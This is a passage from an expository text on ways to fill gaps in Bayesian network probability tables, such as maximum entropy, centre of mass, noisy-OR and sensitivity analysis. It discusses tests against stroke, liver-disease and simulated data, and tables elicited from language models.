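If all values of r are equally probable at first, their average is 0.5, and the probability of the disease after a high reading is still 0.545. But r has a 90 per cent chance of being between 0.05 and 0.95, and the probability of the disease falls from 0.92 to 0.39 over that range. If r were estimated from data on 2,000 people, the corresponding range would be about 0.54 to 0.56. A modeller can report the range along with the answer.

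The second-order distribution can also be used to calculate how likely the ten tests are to change the doctor's decision. If k of the ten people have high readings, the new estimate of r is (k + 1)/12, which is below 0.257 if k is 0, 1 or 2. All eleven values of k are equally probable under this prior, so the tests have a 3 in 11 chance of leading the doctor to start treating patients with high readings. After 2,000 earlier measurements, ten more could move the estimate by no more than about 0.003.

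However, a uniform prior applies the principle of indifference again, this time to the possible distributions. The results therefore still depend on the scale and on the categories in the laboratory's form. With five categories instead of two, a uniform prior over all the distributions lowers the average probability of "high" from 0.5 to 0.2. The choice of prior is still arbitrary, but data can now correct it.

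Evidence about where a probability comes from can supply a better prior. *Invariant Equivocation* (2016) gives the example of a coin that came from one of 52 machines. One makes coins with a probability of heads between 0.48 and 0.52, another between 0.54 and 0.72, and the other fifty between 0.68 and 0.84. Maximising entropy over the possible values gives 0.5, however many machines of each kind there are. Giving each machine the same weight and taking the middle of its range gives 0.75. This still assumes equal probabilities twice, across the machines and within each range, but it takes into account how many machines of each kind there are.

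If the modeller has only a set of admissible distributions and treats them all as equally probable, the result is their average, called the centre of mass. Jaeger (2013), in *Measure Selection*, argues that people often reason this way. When told that a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, they find 0.75 more natural than 0.6, the maximum-entropy answer. He suggests this is because somebody probably tossed the coin many times, observed heads 75 per cent of the time, and added a margin of error.

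The middle isn't always the best guess, though, as another of his examples shows. Two parties contest an election, and one is reported to have at least 5 per cent of the vote and the other at least 55 per cent. Maximum entropy gives the smaller party 45 per cent and the centre of mass gives it 25. But the reported minimums look like a partial count of 60 per cent of the votes, in which case the smaller party will get about 8 per cent. Both examples depend on a guess about how the information arose, and neither method takes that guess as an input.

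Averaging also gives a different answer when we add unrelated variables, a defect already familiar from the consistency arguments. As we add more of them, the average for Jaeger's coin falls from 0.75 towards 0.6.

### The limiting centre of mass

Jeff Paris's alternative for causal networks, which avoids the problem of multiple solutions that he had found, takes this process to its limit. Suppose we split each of the n states into k equal parts and treat all distributions over the parts as equally probable. The density for the original probabilities is then proportional to the product of all the $p_i^{\,k-1}$. As k grows, the density concentrates on the admissible distribution for which

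$$\sum_i \log p_i$$

is greatest. This is the limiting centre of mass. The sum leaves out any states that the knowledge base makes impossible. Since log p falls without limit as p approaches 0, the rule avoids small probabilities more strongly than entropy does. For a die with an expected roll of 5, the three methods give:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.072 | 0.136 | 0.255 | 0.478 |
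| Centre of mass | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.543 |
| Limiting centre of mass | 0.044 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.098 | 0.167 | 0.570 |

The first two rows follow a pattern that *Statistical Mechanics of Inference* (2013) found more generally. Compared with the centre of mass, maximum entropy gives lower values to the largest and smallest probabilities and higher values to those in between. The two methods give similar values when there are many states and the constraints are weak.

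The new rule is related to two methods from earlier sections. Hawes (2007), in *Investigation of Properties of Some Inference Processes*, found that it is the limit of the Rényi family as q approaches 0. It is also a reversed form of maximum entropy. *The Information Geometry of Bregman Divergences and Some Applications in Multi-Expert Reasoning* (2014) considers swapping the two arguments of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. With a uniform starting point, the swapped version maximises the sum of logarithms. Eva and colleagues defended this same inverse divergence for the Judy Benjamin problem.

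In a Bayesian network, the logarithm of a joint probability is the sum of the logarithms of the matching table entries. If the modeller imposes the network's independencies and every combination of values is possible, the sum of these logarithms over all combinations splits into a separate part for each row. When each statement concerns a single row, each row can be solved separately and has one solution, and what we know about an effect can't change the probabilities of its causes. This is why *On Filling-in Missing Conditional Probabilities in Causal Networks* can call the method trivially feasible to compute. In the burglary example, the alarm has a probability of 1/2 whether the daughter calls 60 or 99 per cent of the time when it sounds. But if she always calls when it sounds, one of the four combinations becomes impossible and drops out of the sum, and the alarm's probability falls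 to 1/3.

Paris also argued that the method is easier to justify than maximum entropy when the missing probabilities are objective, such as frequencies in a population. In that case a true value exists and any admissible distribution might be the true one, so an average is a sensible estimate. Paris sees maximum entropy as a way to decide how confident a person should be. In *What You See Is What You Get* (2014), he lists the belief that maximum entropy produces objective facts among three common misunderstandings. The distinction matters for medical networks because most of their entries are meant to be frequencies.

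The argument supports the ordinary centre of mass better than the limiting one. For Jaeger's coin, the limiting centre of mass gives 0.6, the same as maximum entropy. *Invariant Equivocation* proves that if the admissible set is closed and convex and excludes the uniform distribution, both methods give a point on the edge of the set. It describes this as a poor way to estimate an objective probability. The limiting version is stable when we add unrelated variables, but it no longer gives the moderate estimate that made averaging attractive.

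It also doesn't make variables independent by default. In the stroke survey's comparison group, it would put the share of people with both sensory and visual symptoms at 1.8 per cent, six times what independence implies. The modeller has to specify independence through the network's arrows.

Statements that cover several rows cause another difficulty. When each of the two causes has probability 1/2, the limiting centre of mass gives the same table as sequential entropy maximisation. When each has probability 0.1, the limiting centre of mass gives C a probability of 0.72 if one cause is present and 0.56 if both are. Each cause raises the probability of C on average, yet adding the second to the first lowers it. This is consistent with the two studies, but it is a strange default for most pairs of causes.

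### Noisy-OR

A modeller who rejects that default probably has an idea of how the causes work. The noisy-OR formula fills in the conditional probability table by assuming that each cause, when present, has its own independent chance of producing the effect, and that the effect occurs if at least one cause succeeds. An always-present background cause stands for everything the model leaves out.

The effect is absent only if every cause that is present fails. Let u be the probability that the background cause fails and v the probability that A fails when present, and suppose that B fails with the same probability. The probability that C is absent is then u with neither cause, uv with one, and uv² with both. In the original example, where each cause has probability 1/2, the studies imply that

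$$\frac{uv^2 + uv}{2} = 0.3, \qquad \frac{uv + u}{2} = 0.7.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second gives v = 3/7, and substituting this back gives u = 0.98. The probability of C is therefore 1 − 0.98 = 0.02 with neither cause, 1 − 0.42 = 0.58 with one, and 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 with both. Sequential entropy maximisation gave 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

The two methods differ because noisy-OR treats presence and absence differently. Suppose we treat "no A" and "no B" as the causes and "no C" as the effect. The studies' figures stay the same, since "no C" has a probability of 0.7 with "no A" and 0.3 without it. Entropy maximisation therefore gives the same table as before, but noisy-OR now gives C a probability of 0.98 when A and B are both present, 0.42 when one is, and 0.18 when neither is. This new table would suit a case where the absence of either A or B tends to prevent C, as a fire needs both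 fuel and a spark. The original noisy-OR table would suit two infections that can each cause a fever. The studies' figures are the same in both cases, so the choice between 0.02 and 0.18 for a person with neither cause depends entirely on causal knowledge.

Das illustrates when the assumption is reasonable with Pearl's example of a burglar alarm that either a burglar or an earthquake can set off. Reasoning about burglaries has nothing to do with reasoning about earthquakes, so it makes sense to treat their influences on the alarm as independent. In the company example, by contrast, good training may achieve little under bad managers.

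The stroke model of Weitkämper and colleagues uses noisy-OR for a similar reason. Clinical reports usually try to count only the symptoms that a stroke caused. In the model, the stroke causes visual symptoms with probability 0.23 and something else causes them with probability 0.047, so a stroke patient has visual symptoms with probability 1 − 0.77 × 0.953 = 0.27. Treating 0.23 as the complete conditional probability would leave out patients whose symptoms had another cause.

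Noisy-OR needs one number per cause and one for the background, so ten yes-or-no causes require 11 numbers instead of 1,024, one for each row of the full table. The formula can also fail to fit. If the two studies had found probabilities of 0.71 and 0.29, the background cause would need a negative probability of producing C. Other tables would still satisfy the studies, so the modeller would learn that these causes don't combine as noisy-OR assumes, or that the figures are slightly off.

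For causes that interact, Das proposes a different template. The expert imagines a company with, say, very low training and the other factors at the levels that usually accompany it, then gives the probability of each level of efficiency. This takes 15 distributions instead of 125, plus a weight for the importance of each factor. Each row of the table is then a weighted average of these distributions. Suppose the expert gives high efficiency a probability of 0.8 for companies with very high morale, 0.2 for those with very low training and 0.1 for those with very poor managers, with weights of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The row that combines all three gets 0.30, and the expert doesn't have to imagine a company with all three features. But an average can't exceed the largest number that goes into it, so the template can't represent a combination in which high efficiency is more likely than the highest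 of the separate estimates.

### Varying the filled-in value

The modeller can also keep a filled-in number and check how much the answer depends on it, which is called sensitivity analysis. In the simplest version, the modeller changes one entry, rescales the rest of its row, and recalculates the answer. Mauá and colleagues relate strong independence to sensitivity analysis, which treats an imprecise model as partial ignorance of an ideal precise one.

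This takes little computing for a single entry r. Every joint probability is a product with one factor from each table, so it is a linear function of r. A conditional probability is a ratio of sums of joint probabilities and therefore has the form

$$\frac{\alpha r + \beta}{\gamma r + \delta}.$$

Multiplying all four coefficients by the same number doesn't change the curve, so three runs of the network are normally enough to find all of it. For the blood test, the curve is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5r). A doctor who orders a scan whenever the probability of disease is above 0.35 doesn't need to know r, because the probability after a high reading is always at least 0.375. If her threshold is 0.7, her decision changes at r = 0.257. She can ask an expert whether more or less than a quarter of healthy people have high readings, which is easier to answer than exactly how many do.

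Changing one entry at a time can miss the combined effect of several errors. In Lukasiewicz's network, changing any single row within its known range never raises the answer above 0.76, but changing the rows together raises it to 0.84. Someone with a threshold of 0.8 would wrongly conclude from the one-at-a-time analysis that the gaps don't matter. Varying all the rows together over their full ranges finds the true bounds, but this is the same calculation as for a credal network and takes as much computation.

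A quicker check is to fill the gap by several methods and compare the results:

| Method | Both causes | One cause | Neither | Both causes, if each has probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All admissible values | 0.8–1 | 0.4–0.6 | 0–0.2 | 0–1 |
| Sequential entropy | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.925 |
| Average of the admissible tables | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Limiting centre of mass | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
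| Noisy-OR | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

Three of the methods agree in the first three columns only because the problem is symmetrical there, and the last column shows how far apart they can be. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence that a value is right, and disagreement is more useful. For example, if a doctor screens people whose risk is above 5 per cent, noisy-OR implies that she should not screen those with neither cause, while the other three methods imply that she should. When each cause has probability 1/2, the risk for people with neither cause is always t − 0.8, so the decision changes at t = 0.85. A survey of people with neither cause would show whether to screen them and would also fill in the rest of the table.

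## Tests of filled-in values against fuller data

We can tell which method is closest to the truth by comparing the default values each one fills in with data that cover the gap. Comparing the methods with each other shows only how much they disagree.

### Stroke symptoms that occur together

The stroke model of Weitkämper and colleagues allows a comparison of this kind, because their source recorded which symptoms occurred together in the 900 patients. They could therefore hide this information, let maximum entropy replace it, and see what changed. They built three versions of the model:

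- The simplified version uses only the frequency of each symptom among the patients, so the symptoms are independent given a stroke or a transient ischaemic attack (TIA).
- The divided version has separate frequencies for the 409 patients with a TIA, the 254 with a minor stroke and the 237 with a major stroke. Symptoms are independent within each group.
- The full version contains 54 recorded combinations of symptoms and serves as the benchmark.

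The divided version captures some of the correlation between symptoms, because every symptom is more common in major strokes. Arm weakness occurred in 89 per cent of major strokes and 23 per cent of TIAs, and facial palsy in 53 per cent and 9 per cent. A patient with facial palsy has therefore probably had a major stroke, which makes arm weakness more likely. The divided version gives arm weakness a probability of 0.69 for patients with facial palsy, compared with 0.48 for all patients.

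All the versions treat arm and leg weakness as one symptom when diagnosing. That leaves five yes-or-no symptoms and 32 combinations, and each version gives a probability of stroke or TIA for every combination. For weakness and speech trouble with no other symptoms, the benchmark gives 0.345 and the simplified version gives 0.448. The scoring counts the 0.345 they share as a true positive and the extra 0.103 as a false positive. If a version gives less than the benchmark, the shortfall is a false negative.

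Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between the two probabilities. Precision is the proportion of a version's total stroke probability that the benchmark supports, and recall is the proportion of the benchmark's total that the version reproduces.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified | 0.919 | 0.830 | 0.989 |
| Divided | 0.934 | 0.869 | 0.972 |
| Six learned rules | 0.960 | 0.962 | 0.931 |

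The simplified version is wrong by 8.1 percentage points on average, and nearly all of that error is overestimation. An accuracy of 0.919 is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that assigned every combination a stroke probability of zero would score about 0.62.

Individual combinations show what independence gets wrong. The third column here follows from the figures in the simplified version:

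| Symptoms (no others present) | Benchmark | Simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Facial palsy | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| Speech trouble | 0.063 | 0.028 |
| Weakness and facial palsy | 0.089 | 0.203 |
| Weakness and speech trouble | 0.345 | 0.448 |

Among the patients, speech trouble on its own was more common than it would be if the symptoms were independent, and facial palsy without speech trouble was rarer. A doctor who orders a scan whenever the probability of a stroke is above 5 per cent would scan a patient whose only symptom is speech trouble if she used the benchmark, but not if she used the simplified version. The recall of 0.989 does not reveal this error, because the measure adds up probability over all 32 combinations and most of the total comes from combinations where a stroke is likely.

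The equal weighting of combinations also makes the scores hard to interpret. By the model's figures, about 82 per cent of people without a stroke have none of the five symptoms and about six in a billion have all five, yet each of these combinations contributes 1/32 of the score. Weighting combinations by how often they occur among a clinic's patients would give a different accuracy, and possibly a different ranking.

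The last row of the scores shows how much the choice of measure matters. Weitkämper and colleagues trained ProbFOIL 2, a program that learns rules, on the benchmark's own answers, which it compressed into six rules. These rules have the highest accuracy, but each requires at least two symptoms, so a person with speech trouble alone gets a stroke probability of zero. Weitkämper and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unacceptable in medicine, where a missed stroke is usually worse than a false alarm.

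The benchmark describes the same 900 patients as the other versions, and nobody checked any version on new patients. It also keeps both defaults for the comparison group, that symptoms are independent and that facial palsy and speech trouble are evenly split. Because all the versions share both, the scores do not test whether the assumptions are right, although an error in either could change every probability in the table.

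The divided version also seems to contain an error. Its printed program has no line for sensory symptoms in TIA patients, although the source reports them in 58 of the 409. The published probability for weakness with speech trouble, 0.411, matches a calculation without that line. Including it gives 0.396, which is closer to the benchmark's 0.345. The scores of 0.934, 0.869 and 0.972 may therefore differ slightly from what separating the types of stroke would achieve with that line included.

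### Appendicitis and liver disease

Earlier medical systems were tested in settings closer to real patient care, though their tests provide less evidence about entropy itself. LEXMED, an entropy-based program for diagnosing appendicitis, took some of its probabilities from a database and others from specialists. According to the *LEXMED* page of the University of Applied Sciences of Ravensburg-Weingarten, a hospital in Weingarten began testing a prototype in 1999, and the tests were successful. The same page cites an estimate that about 15 per cent of diagnoses were wrong and led to unnecessary operations, which left room for improvement.

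A successful trial of the whole system doesn't show how much maximum entropy contributed, because good data and good rules from specialists might have worked as well with another way of filling the gaps. The database also contained only patients operated on for suspected appendicitis. Suppose 85 per cent of them had the disease, compared with 40 per cent of all the patients a doctor examines for it. If the findings are equally informative in both groups, the system would give a probability of 0.89 to a patient whose probability should be 0.50. Maximising entropy can't correct this, because it takes the figures from the database as given.

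HEPAR II, a network for diagnosing liver disorders, provides a more direct comparison between ways of building tables. It has 70 variables covering 11 diseases and 61 medical findings, according to *Knowledge acquisition from human experts for building Bayesian network models*. In the first version, each patient had exactly one disorder. Onisko, Druzdzel and Wasyluk (2000) changed the network so that a patient could have several, and found that this improved diagnosis even when they counted only one disorder per patient.

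The new version still had to learn its tables from a small set of patient records. Many rows matched few records or none, but noisy-OR has so few numbers to estimate that each record helps estimate several rows. In *Learning Bayesian network parameters from small data sets* (2001), the same researchers reported that the version with noisy-OR tables diagnosed 6.7 per cent better than the plain multiple-disorder version and 14.3 per cent better than the single-disorder one. The first figure is the relevant one here because the second also includes the benefit of allowing several disorders.

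This supports causal templates where causes act separately, as many liver diseases presumably do. It does not compare them with maximum entropy, and it concerns rows with too little data rather than rows for which the modeller has only averages.

*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (1993) supports the same conclusion. It compared three models of internal medicine that used the same probability assessments but different independence assumptions. On 20 difficult published cases, often of patients with several disorders, the noisy-OR model agreed most closely with the accepted diagnoses, though substantial differences remained. Keeping the assessments fixed isolates the effect of the independence assumptions better than most tests do, but 20 cases chosen for their difficulty are a small and unusual sample.

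Diagnostic accuracy is also a poor test of individual table entries. *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters* (2024) added random errors to several medical networks, as well as biased errors that imitated overconfident and underconfident experts. Accuracy declined as the errors grew, but small errors had very little effect. A diagnosis counts as correct as long as the right disease ranks first, whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so two methods can fill a table quite differently and still get the same score. Accuracy is therefore more useful to someone who needs only the most likely disease than to someone who has to decide whether a 5 per cent risk justifies a scan.

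### Choosing among estimates that fit equally well

Pendharkar (2008), in *Maximum entropy and least square error minimizing procedures*, proposed filling in missing table entries by either maximising entropy or minimising squared error. He objected that existing methods assumed particular probability distributions. He solved the optimisation problems with genetic algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and repeatedly combine and alter the better ones. These algorithms can be useful when independence conditions or other nonlinear constraints create several local maxima. But finding the table with the most entropy does not show that its entries are accurate.

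*Improving parameter learning of Bayesian nets from incomplete data* (Corani and De Campos, 2011) tested accuracy on a related problem, in which values are missing from the data, as when a patient's record lacks a test result. The usual method, expectation-maximisation, starts from a guess at the probability tables, uses it to estimate the missing values, recalculates the tables from the completed data, and repeats. Different starting guesses can lead to very different tables that fit the data almost equally well. Modellers normally run the method many times and keep the tables with the best score, which combines fit to the data with a mild penalty against extreme values.

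Corani and De Campos instead discarded the tables that scored below 95 per cent of the best score, then chose the remaining table with the greatest entropy. They therefore used entropy only to choose between estimates that the data supported almost equally well. They also tried averaging the tables from all the runs.

The tests used simulated data, so the right answers were known. Each test drew random probability tables for a network, generated 100 or 200 cases, deleted 30 or 60 per cent of the values at random, and ran expectation-maximisation 30 times. There were 300 tests for each setting. Two of the networks, Asia and Alarm, are standard medical examples, and the others were computer-generated.

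| Network | Reduction in median divergence, greatest entropy | Reduction in median divergence, averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 4–10% | 8–21% |
| Alarm | 7–12% | 11–21% |
| Random networks | 6–11% | 18–25% |

The divergence measures how far the true joint distribution is from the estimated one, and the reductions are relative to keeping the best-scoring table. Both alternatives helped more when more values were missing. Averaging did better than entropy on every network, so these results are weak evidence for maximum entropy in particular.

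Part of the problem was that the entropy method was limited to the 30 tables the runs produced. It did much better with a program that searched all high-scoring tables. On a chain of three variables, where the middle one was missing in 85 per cent of cases, this search reduced the median divergence by 29 and 32 per cent in two settings, while averaging reduced it by 22 per cent in both. On another small network, averaging still did better. Corani and De Campos also computed the table with the highest possible score for that network and found it worse than the best one from the usual runs. This suggests that the highest-scoring tables were fitting accidents in the sample, and that preferring even probabilities protected against this.

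The true tables were randomly generated. Real tables may have more entries near 0 or 1, and the preference could then help less or do harm. More importantly, the tests always included data relevant to the answer, whereas a row with no data would get its value from the penalty and the entropy criterion alone.

### Tables elicited from language models

Since 2025, researchers have also compared equal probabilities with estimates from language models, whose training text contains a great deal about the variables. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, used 80 published networks from fields such as medicine, engineering and business. They gave each model the graph and a description of the variables, and asked it for the probabilities in every row of every table. In the better of their two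 schemes, they asked about each value separately and rescaled the answers to add up to 1. They measured the divergence between the resulting joint distribution and the published one.

Uniform tables did better than all the other uninformed baselines, including random numbers and questions with the variable names scrambled. Some of this advantage follows from using divergence as the measure. If the true probability is 0.9, a default of 0.5 has a divergence of 0.53 bits, while a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 averages 0.97 bits. For a yes-or-no row, random guessing is 0.44 bits worse on average whatever the true probability is, because confident guesses in the wrong direction produce very large divergences.

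The language models did better still. With separate questions, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3 and o3-mini all beat the uniform tables at a significance level of 0.01. Gemini 1.5 Pro did so at 0.05, and DeepSeek-V3 only at 0.1. These levels show how consistent the advantage was across the 80 networks, not how large it was. Nafar and colleagues discuss when "even modest improvements" over uniform tables would justify the cost.

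The type of question affected the results, and using the probabilities with which a model would produce words such as "true" and "false" gave worse results than random numbers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks with extreme probabilities and worst on those with moderate ones, which suggests overconfidence. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones available at the end of 2026, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would do.

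A modeller can also combine a language model's answer with data by treating it as a number of imaginary observations. If $q_i$ is the model's probability for value i, $c_i$ is the number of real cases with that value, and α is the weight of the prior, the estimate is

$$p_i = \frac{\alpha q_i + c_i}{\alpha + \sum_j c_j}.$$

Suppose a language model estimates a 0.2 probability that a healthy person has a high blood-test reading, the laboratory finds one high reading among ten healthy people, and α is 10. The estimate is then (2 + 1)/20 = 0.15. Starting from equal probabilities would give (5 + 1)/20 = 0.30.

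In the tests by Nafar and colleagues, priors from GPT-4o consistently did better than uniform priors with the same amount of data, most clearly with between 3 and 30 cases. Three cases plus the GPT-4o prior gave better tables than 30 cases alone. The prior still helped somewhat with 1,000 cases, because rare combinations of parent values had hardly any data. With 10,000 cases, using only the data was best.

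They also tested whether better tables lead to better classification, using nine datasets and the F₁ score, which combines precision and recall. With ten training cases, adding GPT-4o's priors raised the average score from 0.63 to 0.70 for one kind of network and from 0.69 to 0.72 for another. With all the training data, the differences were not statistically significant. The baseline used the data alone, so these figures don't show an advantage over uniform priors. Without data, GPT-4o's tables could be badly wrong. On a dataset of votes in the US House of Representatives, they scored 0.24 and 0.40 in the two networks, while random answers scored 0.52.

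The main doubt about the 80-network result is that the language models may have seen the networks, which are public, in training. Nafar and colleagues can't rule this out. A model that had memorized a published table would do worse on a gap that nobody has filled. The tables are also an imperfect standard because modellers often take such numbers from experts, so a language model's estimates may match expert opinion rather than measured frequencies.

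A method that uses a language model can still assume equal probabilities. *ANCHOR* (2026) gets the conditional probabilities in a network from a language model, but gives the possible outcomes equal probabilities before considering the evidence. If the evidence is five times as likely under one of two outcomes, that outcome gets a probability of 0.83. If that outcome actually occurs in only one case in ten, the correct probability is 0.36.

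### Accuracy and reasonable defaults

These tests measure how close filled-in values come to other figures in particular domains. They don't show whether it was rational to adopt a value before seeing those figures. A modeller who knows only how often each stroke symptom occurs has no figure connecting speech trouble with facial palsy, so learning later that they occur together doesn't show that assuming independence was foolish. A default of 0.5 that turns out to be right in one table may still have been unjustified.

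The results can still change which assumptions are reasonable in later models. A modeller who knows that severe strokes cause many symptoms at once has a reason to expect the same of other diseases that vary in severity. If she then fills in a table for one of those diseases by assuming its symptoms are independent, she leaves out this knowledge.
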